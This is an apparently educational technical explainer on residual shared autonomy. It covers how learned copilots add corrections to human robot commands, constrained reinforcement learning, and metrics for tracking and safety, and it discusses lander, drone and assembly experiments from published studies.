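# Shared autonomy with learned corrections: following the operator and keeping the robot safe

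## How a learned correction is added to an operator's command

In shared autonomy, a person and a computer program control a robot together. The person gives commands through a joystick, steering wheel or other input device, and the program adjusts each command before the motors carry it out. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues trace the idea to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, when engineers wanted to operate machines in space. Signal delays made direct control awkward, and no robot could yet work reliably alone. Most recent research concerns assistive devices, robot arms and medical robots.

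In residual shared autonomy the program learns a correction, and the robot adds that correction to whatever the person commanded. Take a pilot who is flying a drone through a warehouse and pushes the stick towards a wall. Write a_h for the operator command, a_r for the correction and a for the executed command, the one the drone carries out:

a = a_h + a_r

Suppose the pilot commands 2 metres per second forwards. In the middle of the room the correction should be zero, so that the drone does exactly what the pilot asked. Just short of the wall it should be about −2, which leaves the drone hovering, or −2.5, which backs it away. A correction large enough to cancel or reverse the command is called an override. A learned program called the copilot produces the correction. The copilot is a policy, a rule (here a neural network) that turns the current situation into an action. Its input includes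 both the robot's state and the pilot's latest command.

The robot usually clips the sum of the command and the correction to its physical limits. Designers sometimes cap the correction too. If the correction can never exceed 1 metre per second, the copilot cannot stop a drone whose pilot is commanding 2 metres per second, however much it is trained.

### Blending and switching

Two older arrangements do the same job differently. In blending, the robot works out a complete command of its own and executes a weighted average:

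a = (1 − α)a_h + αa_robot

The weight α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, argued that many existing kinds of assistance fit this pattern. In their own version, the robot guesses which object the person is reaching for, plans a movement towards it, and sets α according to its confidence in the guess. Switching gives full control to one party at a time. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching as a special case of blending, in which α jumps between 0 and 1. Both remain in use. Among 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, Hagenow and colleagues counted 32 that blend inputs and 12 in which person and machine take turns.

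The blending formula above rearranges to a = a_h + α(a_robot − a_h), so every blend is also an operator command plus a correction. Computing this correction requires a separate robot command, a_robot, and therefore some notion of where the robot should go. Whenever the two commands differ, blending pulls the robot away from the operator's choice, even if both commands are safe. A copilot that learns the correction a_r directly doesn't need a separate robot command and can leave a safe operator command unchanged.

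A task takes longer when the robot guesses wrong. In an 8-person study of a robot arm, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*) found that grasping took about 28 seconds on average, and that tasks with a wrong prediction took 30 seconds longer than tasks with a right one. They compared timid assistance, which never took full control, with aggressive assistance, which took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. They estimated that aggressive assistance saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases.

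Averaging can also combine two safe paths into an unsafe one. If the pilot means to pass a pillar on the left and the robot plans to pass it on the right, the average path runs into the pillar. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traced such failures to optimising the robot's plan without regard to the operator and averaging afterwards. A copilot takes the operator's command as an input, and its training scores the result of adding its correction to that command, so it can learn which sums end in a collision, although it is not guaranteed to.

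Averaging also weakens both commands. With α at one half, if the pilot commands 2 metres per second and the robot commands 0, the vehicle still moves into the wall at 1 metre per second. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, found a similar problem with the roles reversed, when people used a gamepad to correct a large pretrained model that was driving a robot arm. In simulation, 14 people succeeded in 44.0% of trials with an equal blend, the same rate as with no assistance, and in 65.5% when touching the stick gave them full control. One task required a steady push against the model's motion, and equal and opposite commands cancel out when averaged. On a real arm the gap was smaller, with 64.3% success for the blend and 77.4% for full control.

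Switching control to the machine avoids dilution but discards whatever was good in the pilot's command. If the pilot is flying towards the wall and also sideways along it, only the forward part of the command is dangerous. Switching replaces both parts, while a correction can subtract the forward part and leave the sideways part unchanged.

### From correcting a controller to correcting a person

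Learned corrections were first used on robots that had no human operator. In December 2018, two groups proposed nearly the same method for improving an existing robot controller. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) took decent but imperfect controllers and trained a neural network whose output they added to the controller's. One of their six simulated tasks required a robot to pull an object within reach using a hook. A hand-written routine did this perfectly with a simple block but mostly failed once the team added irregular objects and hidden bumps on the table. With the learned correction, the robot was able to complete this harder version.

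Two details of their method carried over to later work. First, they set the last layer of the network to zero before training, so the correction starts at zero and does not make a good controller worse at the outset. Second, training requires only the original controller's outputs, not its inner workings, so that controller can be a person.

*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to a physical arm that had to slide a block between two standing blocks without toppling them. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-designed controller succeeded in all 20 attempts, with or without the learned correction. When they were misaligned, it succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts without the correction and 15 of 20 with it.

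In both projects the designers knew the goal and could reward the robot for reaching it. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, replaced the controller with a person flying a simulated lander or drone, and treated the person's goal as unknown. Because only the pilot knows where the target is, the designer can no longer reward progress towards it and has to rely on requirements that hold whatever the pilot is trying to do, such as not crashing. Training also takes millions of time steps, far more than anyone will sit through, so a surrogate operator, a model that stands in for the person, has to supply the commands.

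The original command also carries more weight in shared autonomy. Silver and colleagues treated a poor controller's outputs as mere hints, which a learned program could ignore without anyone objecting, but an operator who steers left will object if the robot goes right. Some current systems do learn the task. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), the copilot trains on task success and adds fine adjustments to the broad motion the person supplies. Even there, the combined command is meant to preserve what the operator intended.

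### Rewards, penalties and constraints

Almost all copilots of this kind learn by reinforcement learning. The copilot tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward.

A penalty is an amount the designer subtracts from the reward when something bad happens. In simulation, Johannink and colleagues' reward was minus the distance between the block and its goal, minus λ times the tilt of the two standing blocks. The penalty weight λ sets how much extra distance is worth accepting to avoid a degree of tilt. For a copilot, it would set how much correction of the operator's commands is worth accepting to avoid a crash. Nobody knows beforehand what crash rate a given λ will produce, and a single fixed weight often fails to make the copilot both obedient and safe.

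A constraint states the limit directly. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the reward, and the chance of moving from one state to the next, where that chance depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, such as 1 for each crash, and a ceiling d on the expected total. Among the policies that stay under the ceiling, training looks for the one with the most reward. For a copilot, a natural problem of this type is:

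minimise the average size of a_r, subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_C is the expected cost. Both halves are necessary. Schaff and Walter point out that a copilot can satisfy a no-collision constraint trivially, by cancelling every command so that the vehicle stays still. Asking for the smallest correction rules that out, provided that the operator's own commands aren't so bad that standing still is the cheapest cure.

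The Lagrange multiplier is the standard device for solving such a problem. It folds the constraint into one quantity to minimise, the average size of a_r plus λ(J_C − d), and then adjusts λ during training. A simple rule is:

new λ = old λ + η(J_C − d), never below zero

where η is a small step size. Say the ceiling is 1 crash in 100 flights and the copilot currently allows 6. The bracket is positive, λ grows, and crashes weigh more in the next round of training. If the rate falls to 1 in 200, the bracket turns negative, λ shrinks and the copilot gives some control back. The same symbol λ thus stands for a penalty weight when the designer fixes it and for a multiplier when training moves it. The practical gain is that the designer chooses d, which is in crashes, and leaves the exchange rate to the algorithm.

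The constraint limits only an average, so a copilot that meets it may still crash once in 100 flights. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy can also break the limit while the multiplier is still adapting, and the method does not replace a hard safety filter, which checks every command before execution. The multiplier can also oscillate, and *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) cites a refinement of the update rule meant to damp the oscillations.

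### Unavoidable and needless correction

How little a copilot changes the pilot's commands is a poor measure of the copilot, because it is there to change unsafe ones. If a pilot commands the drone into a wall, the copilot has to change the command to keep the drone safe. The unavoidable deviation is the size of the smallest change that would do so. It depends on the pilot's command and the wall, so the copilot cannot reduce it. A needless correction is a change to a command that would have been safe if executed as given.

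Whether a command is safe depends on whether the drone can still avoid a collision afterwards. Suppose the drone flies at 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 0.5 metres to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate), plus 0.2 metres if the system reacts a tenth of a second late, for a total of 0.7 metres. Three metres from the wall, the pilot's forward command is safe because the drone has ample room to brake later. At 0.7 metres, it is no longer safe. A copilot that starts braking at three metres will rarely crash, but it will frustrate a pilot who wants to inspect the wall.

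Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, make this intuition exact. They check whether a backup policy could bring the robot from a given state into a small region already proved safe, within a fixed time and without a violation on the way. A command is safe if the backup policy can still do this from the state the command leads to. The check depends on an accurate model of the robot, however. With gusts of wind, or a battery that weakens the brakes, waiting until 0.7 metres is too late, and some of the correction that looked needless was a sensible margin.

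Many training objectives do not distinguish necessary corrections from unnecessary ones. They penalize each unit of correction at the same rate, whether it prevents a drone from crashing or needlessly changes its course in open space.

### Measuring tracking

Tracking is how closely the executed command, or the resulting motion, follows what the operator asked for. The simplest measure is the mean size of the correction over all time steps. Root-mean-square deviation is the square root of the mean squared difference between the executed and operator commands, so large differences count for more. A third measure is the share of time steps in which the correction exceeds a threshold, which is needed because a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero.

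Here is how they can disagree. Let full stick be 1, and imagine two copilots over a 20-second flight of 1,000 time steps.

| | Copilot A | Copilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.02 at every step | 2.0 at 10 steps, otherwise 0 |
| Mean size of correction | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Root-mean-square deviation | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Share of steps altered | 100% | 1% |

The mean correction is the same for both copilots. But copilot A adds a drift that the pilot may never notice, while copilot B turns full forward into full reverse for a fifth of a second. That reversal is right if there is a wall ahead, but it could be disastrous if a person is standing behind the drone, and the small mean doesn't show it. The root-mean-square correction better reflects the size of the reversal, but it doesn't distinguish helpful corrections from harmful ones, so a copilot that saved the drone scores worse than one that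 let it crash. The share of steps altered reverses the ranking because it counts small and large corrections equally. With a threshold of 0.05, copilot A's share would be zero.

These figures can separate unavoidable from needless correction only if the commands are first sorted into safe and dangerous. Where a simulator is available, each command can be tested directly by replaying the moment with the command unchanged, then letting the best available braking policy take over. If the robot survives, the command counts as safe. The average correction applied to safe commands then measures needless correction.

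Researchers also ask operators about their experience. Schaff and Walter had participants rate qualities such as a copilot's responsiveness and trustworthiness on a five-point scale. By Hagenow and colleagues' count, the field's most common instrument is the NASA task load index, a questionnaire about how demanding the work felt. Ratings capture preferences that task scores miss. In a case study by Zhou and colleagues, an experienced robot user with quadriplegia ranked plain remote control first, although with assistance he succeeded at least as often and finished sooner. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants preferred slightly slower assistance because they felt more in control. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* that frequent overrides without clear justification reduce trust.

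But users can feel in control when they aren't. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's users followed the robot's motion without realising that it had taken over, and thought it matched their intentions very well. Samples are also small. In the studies Hagenow and colleagues reviewed that had more than two participants, the median was 10.

### Measuring safety

The usual safety measure is the crash rate, which is the share of trials that end in a crash, or more generally the violation rate, which is the share of trials or time steps with a violation. A robot that enters a forbidden zone for one step of each 1,000-step trial has a violation rate of 100% when counted by trials but 0.1% when counted by steps.

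A robot that never moves is perfectly safe on either count. One of Schaff and Walter's drone copilots cut a simulated pilot's crash rate from 23% to under 1%, but also cut the success rate from 68% to 6%. A crash rate therefore means little without a record of how often the operator completed the task. It also means little over a handful of trials, since a drone that crashes in 13% of flights would still get through 20 flights without a crash about one time in sixteen.

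Time to first failure measures how long the robot runs before it fails, so it distinguishes a copilot that delays a crash from one that fails at once. But it favors slower robots, since a drone flying at a tenth of the speed takes ten times as long to reach the same wall. Distance covered before the first failure is often a fairer measure. Some trials reach the time limit without a failure, and either excluding them or counting the time limit as a failure makes a good copilot look worse than it is.

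The last measure concerns the training process. Reinforcement learning involves chance, so two runs of the same program with different random starting points can produce copilots of quite different quality. An average over runs hides the bad copilot, which may be the one somebody installs. Yun and colleagues therefore report the lowest safety rate among 10 trained models. A minimum tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so the worst of 10 isn't comparable to the worst of 3, and a method can look robust simply because its designers trained it fewer times.

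### Drawing and reading a trade-off curve

Nearly every copilot has a setting that controls how much it intervenes, such as a penalty weight, a limit on crashes, or the distance at which braking begins. A single pair of tracking and safety scores therefore describes the system at only one setting. To measure how tracking and safety trade off, evaluators vary the setting, retrain where necessary, and test every version with the same operators in the same situations. They then plot deviation from the operator's commands against crash rate and draw a line through the points, which is called the trade-off curve.

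Its two ends need no training. With no copilot the deviation is zero, and the crash rate is whatever the operators manage by themselves. With a copilot that cancels everything, a drone that starts from a stable hover never crashes, and the deviation equals the full size of the commands. A useful copilot lies well below the straight line between those ends. Suppose two systems produced these invented results, with deviation as a fraction of full stick:

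| Setting | System A: deviation, crashes | System B: deviation, crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05, 12% | 0.11, 5% |
| Medium | 0.10, 5% | 0.18, 3% |
| Strong | 0.40, 1% | 0.25, 1% |

If A's designers publish results for the medium setting and B's publish results for the strong one, readers see a deviation of 0.10 with a 5% crash rate for A, and 0.25 with 1% for B. A appears to follow the operator more closely and B appears safer, but these results don't show which system is better. At an equal crash rate of 1%, A needs a deviation of 0.40 and B only 0.25, so B is better for anyone who requires that level of safety. At 5%, A deviates slightly less than B. Which system is better therefore depends on how many crashes the user can tolerate.

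Equal safety is the right basis for comparison because some deviations from the operator's command are unavoidable if the robot is to stay safe, and others are needless. If two systems face the same dangerous commands and prevent the same share of crashes, their unavoidable deviations should be roughly equal, and most of the remaining gap is needless correction. The match is only rough because an early correction leads the robot into different situations later. It is still better than comparing raw deviations, since a system can score well on those by failing to intervene when it should. Yun and colleagues' lane-keeping test has an example of the opposite trade-off, in which safety improved but tracking got worse.

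Published results seldom allow such a comparison. Hagenow and colleagues found no unified benchmarks for shared autonomy, and many of the papers they reviewed used measures made for their own task. Even a carefully drawn curve applies only to the operators who produced it, because people change their commands when a machine helps them. In Dragan and Srinivasa's robot-arm study, users became less precise about their own motions when the assistance was aggressive.

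## A simulated lander and a drone: the smallest correction that avoids a crash

Schaff and Walter used residual learning to overcome the limits of an earlier copilot. Reddy, Dragan and Levine had trained that copilot in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) without giving it the vehicle's physics, a list of possible goals or a model of the pilot. Their main test was Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player lands a small spacecraft between two flags.

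Their copilot estimates a value for every available action, which is the total future reward it expects if the vehicle takes that action now. It discards the actions whose value is too low and executes whichever remaining action is closest to the pilot's choice. An action a survives if

Q′(s, a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(s, a*)

where s is the current situation (including the pilot's input), a* is the best action, and Q′ is an action's value measured from that of the worst one. The tolerance α runs from 0, where only the best action survives, to 1, where the pilot always gets their way. Say the best action is worth 10 and the pilot's choice is worth 7. With α at 0.2 the cut-off is 8, so the copilot overrides the pilot. With α at 0.6, the value used when people played the game, the cut-off is 4 and the pilot's choice stands.

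This works when there are few actions to compare. The lander had six (engine on or off, combined with steering left, right or neither), and a real drone in a small follow-up study had 18. A joystick that sets thrust anywhere between zero and full allows a continuous range of actions, which can't all be listed and compared.

The copilot also needed feedback from its user, because part of its reward depended on whether the flight had achieved what the user wanted. The rest was general, such as a penalty for speed and tilt. Schaff and Walter objected that reinforcement learning needs so many flights that rating each one could exhaust the user, and that the copilot needs retraining for each new task.

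All 12 people who played the game for Reddy and colleagues landed more often and crashed less with the copilot. But participants also found that it stabilised the craft too aggressively, which slowed their descent, and the same complaint came up again two years later.

### The objective and the training loop

Schaff and Walter dropped the user's feedback and kept only a general reward, R_general, for things that matter whatever the pilot is trying to do. Their copilot solves this problem:

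minimise E‖a_r‖ subject to J > d

Here ‖a_r‖ is the size of the correction, E is the average over many flights, and J is the expected total of R_general in a flight, with later rewards counting slightly less. The designer picks the threshold d.

A constrained problem usually limits something undesirable, such as the number of crashes. This one instead sets a minimum for the reward R_general. Because R_general also covers speed and tilt, a designer can't infer a crash rate from that minimum.

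Both averages also depend on the pilot. If the training pilot already scores above d unaided, the best correction is zero, so the copilot learns to do nothing. If the pilot is very bad, d may be impossible to reach.

The Lagrangian combines the two requirements:

minimise over copilots, maximise over λ ≥ 0: E‖a_r‖ + λ(d − J)

Training then alternates between two updates. The first changes θ, the weights of the copilot's neural network, and the second changes the multiplier λ:

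θ ← θ − α_θ ∇_θ [E‖a_r‖ / (1 + λ) + λ L_PPO / (1 + λ)]

λ ← λ + α_λ ∇_λ [softplus(λ)(d − J)]

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the bracketed quantity grows fastest, and α_θ and α_λ are step sizes. L_PPO is the loss used by proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reducing this loss raises J in steps small enough to keep training stable. The softplus function, log(1 + e^λ), is always positive, so the multiplier is never negative.

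Dividing by 1 + λ makes the two weights sum to one. At λ = 1 the correction and the reward have equal weight, and at λ = 9 the correction has 10% of the weight. λ is a Lagrange multiplier, so it rises while the reward is below d and falls once the reward is above d.

If d is too high for any copilot to reach with that pilot, d − J stays positive, λ keeps growing, and the weight on the correction shrinks towards zero (at λ = 99 it is 1%). The copilot then maximises R_general almost regardless of how much it changes the pilot's commands.

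At each training step, a simulated pilot chooses a command, the copilot chooses a correction, and the simulator executes the sum and returns the next state and a reward. After a batch of steps, the program updates θ and λ and collects another batch.

Training ran for 100 million steps. Lunar Lander runs at 50 steps a second, so a person would have had to play for 23 days without a break to provide that many. During the first 100,000 steps, the copilot made no corrections while part of its network learned to predict how well the pilot would do alone.

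### Why holding still costs too much

R_general does not reward the vehicle for getting anywhere, so a copilot could satisfy the constraint by making the drone hover in place. But this would take large corrections to the operator's commands, which training penalizes.

In an invented flight of 1,000 steps, the pilot's commands average 0.6 of full stick, and 50 of them are dangerous. Cancelling every command requires an average correction of 0.6 per step. Correcting only the 50 dangerous commands, by 1.2 each, reduces that average to 0.06. If both strategies avoid a crash, the objective's penalty for selective correction is a tenth as large.

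Holding a vehicle still can take an even larger correction than cancelling the operator's commands. If the copilot cancels the lander's commands, the engine is off and the lander falls. The drone is a little easier to keep in the air because, according to the code that Schaff and Walter released, the middle position of the thrust stick produces exactly enough lift to hold it up. But the other controls set angular acceleration, so cancelling a command doesn't stop a spin that has already begun. The simulator also applies small random forces to the drone. To hold it still, the copilot has to keep adding commands of its own.

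The objective penalizes the size of a correction rather than its square. Squaring would reduce the penalty for a 0.02 nudge to 0.0004, so constant slight steering would barely be penalized.

All this relies on dangerous commands being rare. If 900 of the 1,000 commands were dangerous, correcting them one by one would give an average penalty of 1.08 per step, and cancelling everything would give a lower penalty.

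### Three tasks and three kinds of simulated pilot

Schaff and Walter used two simulated vehicles. In Lunar Lander, the pilot now had continuous control of vertical and sideways thrust. In Lunar Reacher, the pilot flew the same spacecraft to a floating target, which could be in a top corner of the screen. The same copilot assisted in both games and received no information about which one the pilot was playing. In Drone Reacher, the pilot flew a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) to a floating target by controlling its thrust and its rotation about three axes.

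For all three tasks, R_general penalised crashing and leaving the area. It also included a shaping term, a smaller reward that guides the copilot towards promising behaviour early in training. This term favoured low speed and upright or level flight. The lander's reward also included a small fuel penalty.

To build surrogate operators, the team collected 100 flights from 9 participants for the lander and 30 flights from 14 participants for the drone, then trained one neural network per person to reproduce that person's commands. The participants were novices, and the networks learned human-like errors. During training, the program swapped one surrogate for another about once every 1,000 steps.

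For comparison, they made two more pilots by handicapping an expert program. The delayed pilot repeated its previous action with 80% probability at each step, so it held each action for five steps on average. The noisy pilot took a random action half the time. The team trained a separate copilot with each kind of pilot and tested every pairing of pilot and copilot for 1,000 episodes.

These are the lander results, with the success rate first and the crash rate second:

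| Lander copilot | Delayed pilot | Noisy pilot | Imitated pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9%, 56.7% | 19.9%, 79.4% | 0.3%, 99.6% |
| Trained on delayed pilot | 55.2%, 39.7% | 49.3%, 49.5% | 0.9%, 98.8% |
| Trained on noisy pilot | 82.8%, 7.3% | 86.6%, 3.6% | 14.7%, 48.1% |
| Trained on imitated pilots | 62.4%, 29.3% | 60.2%, 16.1% | 0.3%, 1.5% |

Every copilot reduced every pilot's crash rate, and none made any pilot succeed less often. The drone results are much less even:

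| Drone copilot | Delayed pilot | Noisy pilot | Imitated pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6%, 23.4% | 77.2%, 21.2% | 1.8%, 90.0% |
| Trained on delayed pilot | 6.0%, 0.8% | 0.8%, 7.5% | 0.5%, 18.3% |
| Trained on noisy pilot | 70.0%, 20.2% | 91.7%, 0.2% | 0.4%, 75.8% |
| Trained on imitated pilots | 68.6%, 20.0% | 86.8%, 0.2% | 0.3%, 0.1% |

The copilot trained on the noisy pilot nearly eliminated that pilot's crashes and raised the success rate from 77.2% to 91.7%. The copilot trained on the delayed pilot also nearly eliminated its pilot's crashes, but the success rate fell to 6.0%. In 93% of flights, the drone neither crashed nor reached the target, and most of these presumably ran out of time.

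A thousand episodes are enough to measure one copilot's performance to within two or three percentage points, but they can't show whether a second training run with the same pilot and settings would produce a similar copilot. Schaff and Walter describe training one copilot for each kind of pilot, so the failure with the delayed pilot could partly be due to an unlucky training run.

### Tests with people

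For the human studies, Schaff and Walter chose the copilots trained on imitated pilots. Sixteen people played the two lander games and 16 flew the drone. Each person flew 20 test episodes with the copilot and 20 with a placebo that left every command unchanged. The episodes came in random order, and participants did not know which kind they were flying.

In Lunar Lander, participants flying with the copilot succeeded 90% of the time on average, and each participant's improvement over the placebo was statistically significant. The same was true in Lunar Reacher. Participants assisted by the 2018 copilot had landed between 30% and 80% of the time, even though Reddy and colleagues had strengthened the spacecraft's legs to make the game easier. The two results aren't strictly comparable, however, because the 2018 participants had only the six discrete actions.

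The drone results were weaker. Eleven of the 16 participants crashed significantly less with the copilot, but only seven succeeded significantly more often. Participants rated the copilot above the placebo for helpfulness, trustworthiness and collaboration, but Schaff and Walter report no gain in responsiveness or consistency, where it had also scored higher in the lander games. Participants often remarked that the copilot overrode them to steady the drone, and that more of their flights timed out as a result.

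### Why the drone copilot overrode its pilots

The reward behind the constraint is one possible cause. A quadrotor has to tilt to travel and pick up some speed to arrive before time runs out, but R_general rewards level, slow flight, so it discourages what the pilot needs to do. Crash penalties and flying style also count toward a single total with a single threshold, so the copilot can offset a worse score on one with a better score on the other.

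The average rewards in the drone test fit this explanation. Imitated pilots flying alone crashed 90% of the time and averaged −109 points. With the copilot trained on them, they almost never crashed but also almost never arrived, and they averaged −0.1. So a crash loses about 100 points, while hovering until time runs out loses almost none. Only the penalty for corrections protects the pilot's progress, and a large λ makes that penalty small.

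The 2018 copilot adds some circumstantial evidence, since Reddy and colleagues also penalised speed and tilt and their users also complained of heavy-handed stabilisation. But Lunar Reacher required travel too, and its copilot still helped every participant despite being trained with a similar preference for slow, upright flight.

The bigger problem for this explanation is that all three drone copilots had the same R_general. If a preference for slow, level flight were enough to make a copilot keep its pilot from succeeding, all three should have done so. Yet the noisy pilot succeeded in 91.7% of flights with one of them and 86.8% with another. Those two copilots do seem to have slowed the noisy pilot a little, since the share of its flights that ended in neither success nor a crash rose from 1.6% without help to 8.1% and 13.0%. But these shares are far below the 93% for the delayed pilot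 with its own copilot.

The copilots differed in their training pilots. The drone copilot that people flew with had trained on imitated pilots who reached the target in 1.8% of flights and crashed in 90%. With pilots that bad, dangerous commands are no longer rare, and taking over may be the smallest correction that satisfies the constraint. When the same copilot flew with the noisy pilot, it mostly let the pilot's commands through, and it hardly changed the delayed pilot's results. It seems to have learned to intervene when the commands look like a novice's. Human participants, especially those new to the drone, would often have triggered that response.

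The training pilot's incompetence can't fully explain the obstruction either. The delayed pilot had a fairly good success rate (67.6%) and crashed about as often as the noisy pilot, but its copilot was the most obstructive of the three. The type of error may matter more. Random mistakes last for one step and partly cancel out, whereas a delayed pilot keeps turning after it should have stopped, so the copilot may need a strong and persistent counter-command. If that made the threshold hard to reach, λ would have climbed and pushed the copilot towards just hovering.

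The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of the two. The training pilot determines how often the copilot has to step in, and R_general pushes the copilot toward slow, level flight when it does. Retraining the drone copilot on the same pilots, with the threshold applied only to crashes, would separate the two effects. The general form of the method allows this because it permits several constraints, each with its own threshold, but all the experiments used a single combined constraint.

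### When the training pilot doesn't match the real one

A copilot learns from the mistakes of the pilots it is trained with, and different pilots make different mistakes. The lander copilot trained on the delayed pilot was almost useless to the imitated pilots, who still crashed in 98.8% of flights. Only the copilot trained on the imitated pilots kept them from crashing, which is a good reason to have used it with people, even though it wasn't the best copilot for the handicapped experts.

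Reddy and colleagues had seen something similar with a simulated pilot that fired the sideways thrusters towards the landing site but never fired the main engine. This pilot landed successfully 46% of the time with a copilot trained on it, 10% with one trained on a noisy pilot, and never with one trained on a delayed pilot. Its commands showed which way to go, but the copilot had to learn to interpret them that way and to supply the lift itself.

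However, a pilot sometimes does better with a copilot trained on a different pilot. In the lander game, the delayed pilot had an 82.8% success rate with the copilot trained on the noisy pilot, compared with 55.2% with the one trained on the delayed pilot. Schaff and Walter suggest that random actions expose the copilot to a wider range of situations. If so, training on a mixture of pilots might also help, but when they tried it, the delayed and noisy pilots improved only slightly and the imitated pilots crashed a good deal more often.

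A network trained to copy a pilot's commands learns only from the situations that pilot got into. Once the copilot changes the flight path, the network may encounter situations its training data don't cover. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* describes such imitators as brittle for this reason when data are scarce. A person in the same position looks at the screen and steers back towards the flags.

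This probably explains why, with the same copilot, the imitated pilots landed successfully in only 0.3% of flights while real people did so in 90%. The copilot had learned to keep the spacecraft from crashing, which gave people time to land it, but the imitated pilots couldn't use that time. A simulated pilot can therefore be good enough to train a copilot and still be a very poor predictor of how useful the copilot will be to people.

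### From simulation to real robots

These were simulation results from 2020, and later work addressed their weaknesses one at a time. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) criticised the threshold d because choosing a target reward requires a deep understanding of the task and the user. They reversed the problem by having the copilot maximise reward while the designer limits how often it intervenes.

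Walter's own laboratory, at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), acknowledges in *Shared Autonomy in Unprepared Environments* that a badly chosen surrogate operator can produce copilots that are incompatible with real pilots, and gives the 2020 experiments as its example. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues at the laboratory (2023) therefore trained a copilot only on demonstrations of good flying, with no simulated pilot and no reward. The copilot partly scrambles the pilot's command with random noise, then uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to turn the result into something closer to the demonstrations. Adding more noise preserves less of the pilot's intention. In tests with simulated pilots, success rose with the amount of noise up to a point, then fell as the copilot began to ignore where the pilot was going.

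When seventeen people used this copilot in Lunar Lander, their success rate rose from 1.8% to 32.4% and their crash rate fell from 98.2% to 61.2%. The success rate was still well below the 90% in the 2020 study, although no experiment tested both copilots with the same people. Yoneda and colleagues also tested a real robot arm. People using it to place a ring on a post succeeded in every trial with help and in 89% of trials without it.

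Tests on physical drones had begun earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), Backman, Kulić and Chung trained an assistant entirely in simulation. Their simulated users varied in skill, speed, how sharply they moved the stick, and how readily they went along with the assistant. Varying the last of these addresses a gap Schaff and Walter had acknowledged, since people change their behaviour in response to the copilot. In the physical test, 28 people tried to land a real drone on one of nine platforms, from far enough away that they struggled to judge depth. Successful landings rose from 51.4% to 98.2% with the assistant. In a 29-person follow-up, *From Novice to Skilled* (2023), landing success rose from 16.7% to 95.6%.

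These results are strong evidence that an assistant trained on simple simulated users can help real people, but weaker evidence for the 2020 method. Backman and colleagues averaged the pilot's and assistant's commands instead of adding a correction, and their training reward included the distance to the platform the simulated user was aiming for. Their pilots also commanded velocities, and a conventional flight controller kept the drone stable. The 2020 copilot had to do the stabilising itself by changing the pilot's thrust and rotation commands.

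## Assembly by remote control: a correction trained for task success

Schaff and Walter's copilot had no information about its pilot's goal, but in assembly the goal is usually obvious, such as putting a peg in a hole or a nut on a bolt. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues therefore rewarded their copilot for completing the task.

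The operator moves a small replica arm by hand, and a full-sized robot arm copies the position and orientation of its tip. The three tasks, taken from a standard set of assembly tests, are pushing a peg into a hole, fitting a gear onto a shaft so that it meshes with its neighbours, and screwing a large nut onto a bolt. The parts fit with less than a millimetre to spare. People know what to do, but with a limited view and some delay they struggle to line up the parts and press with the right force.

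### A simulated operator from five minutes of data

The team first recorded less than five minutes of a person doing each task with the real arm. They used the recordings to tune a simulator until its arm moved like the real one, and to build the surrogate operator that supplied commands during training.

This surrogate replays pieces of the recordings. It compares the arm's current pose with the recorded ones using a weighted distance:

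d = w₁‖p − p′‖ + w₂ angle(q, q′) + w₃|u − u′|

Here p is the gripper's position, q its orientation and u how far it is open, and the marks denote the recorded values. The surrogate picks one of the k nearest matches at random, favouring the closer ones, and replays a run of 5 to 15 recorded commands from that point. At the real arm's rate of 15 commands a second, each run lasts a third of a second to one second. Bursts of smooth random noise add variety.

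The imitation-trained surrogates of 2020 had to extrapolate in unfamiliar situations. The nearest-neighbour surrogate, apart from the added noise, returns only commands that a person gave, though perhaps in a slightly different situation. Using it assumes that people behave the same way with a copilot as without one, and Sha and colleagues acknowledge that they may not.

### What the reward favours

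The copilot then learned its corrections in simulation, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm as the 2020 copilot. Its input includes the arm's pose and velocity, the positions of the parts and the operator's command. These are the main terms of its reward:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Completing the task | +30, once |
| Failing, for instance by dropping the part | −50 |
| Making a correction | −0.1 per step, times its size |
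| Changing the correction abruptly | −0.1 per step, times the change |
| Tilting the gripper | −1 per step, times the angle |
| Pressing hard | −0.2 per step, times a capped measure of force |
| Holding the part in line with its target | +0.05 per step |

The success bonus is a sparse reward, meaning that the copilot receives nothing for it until the task is complete.

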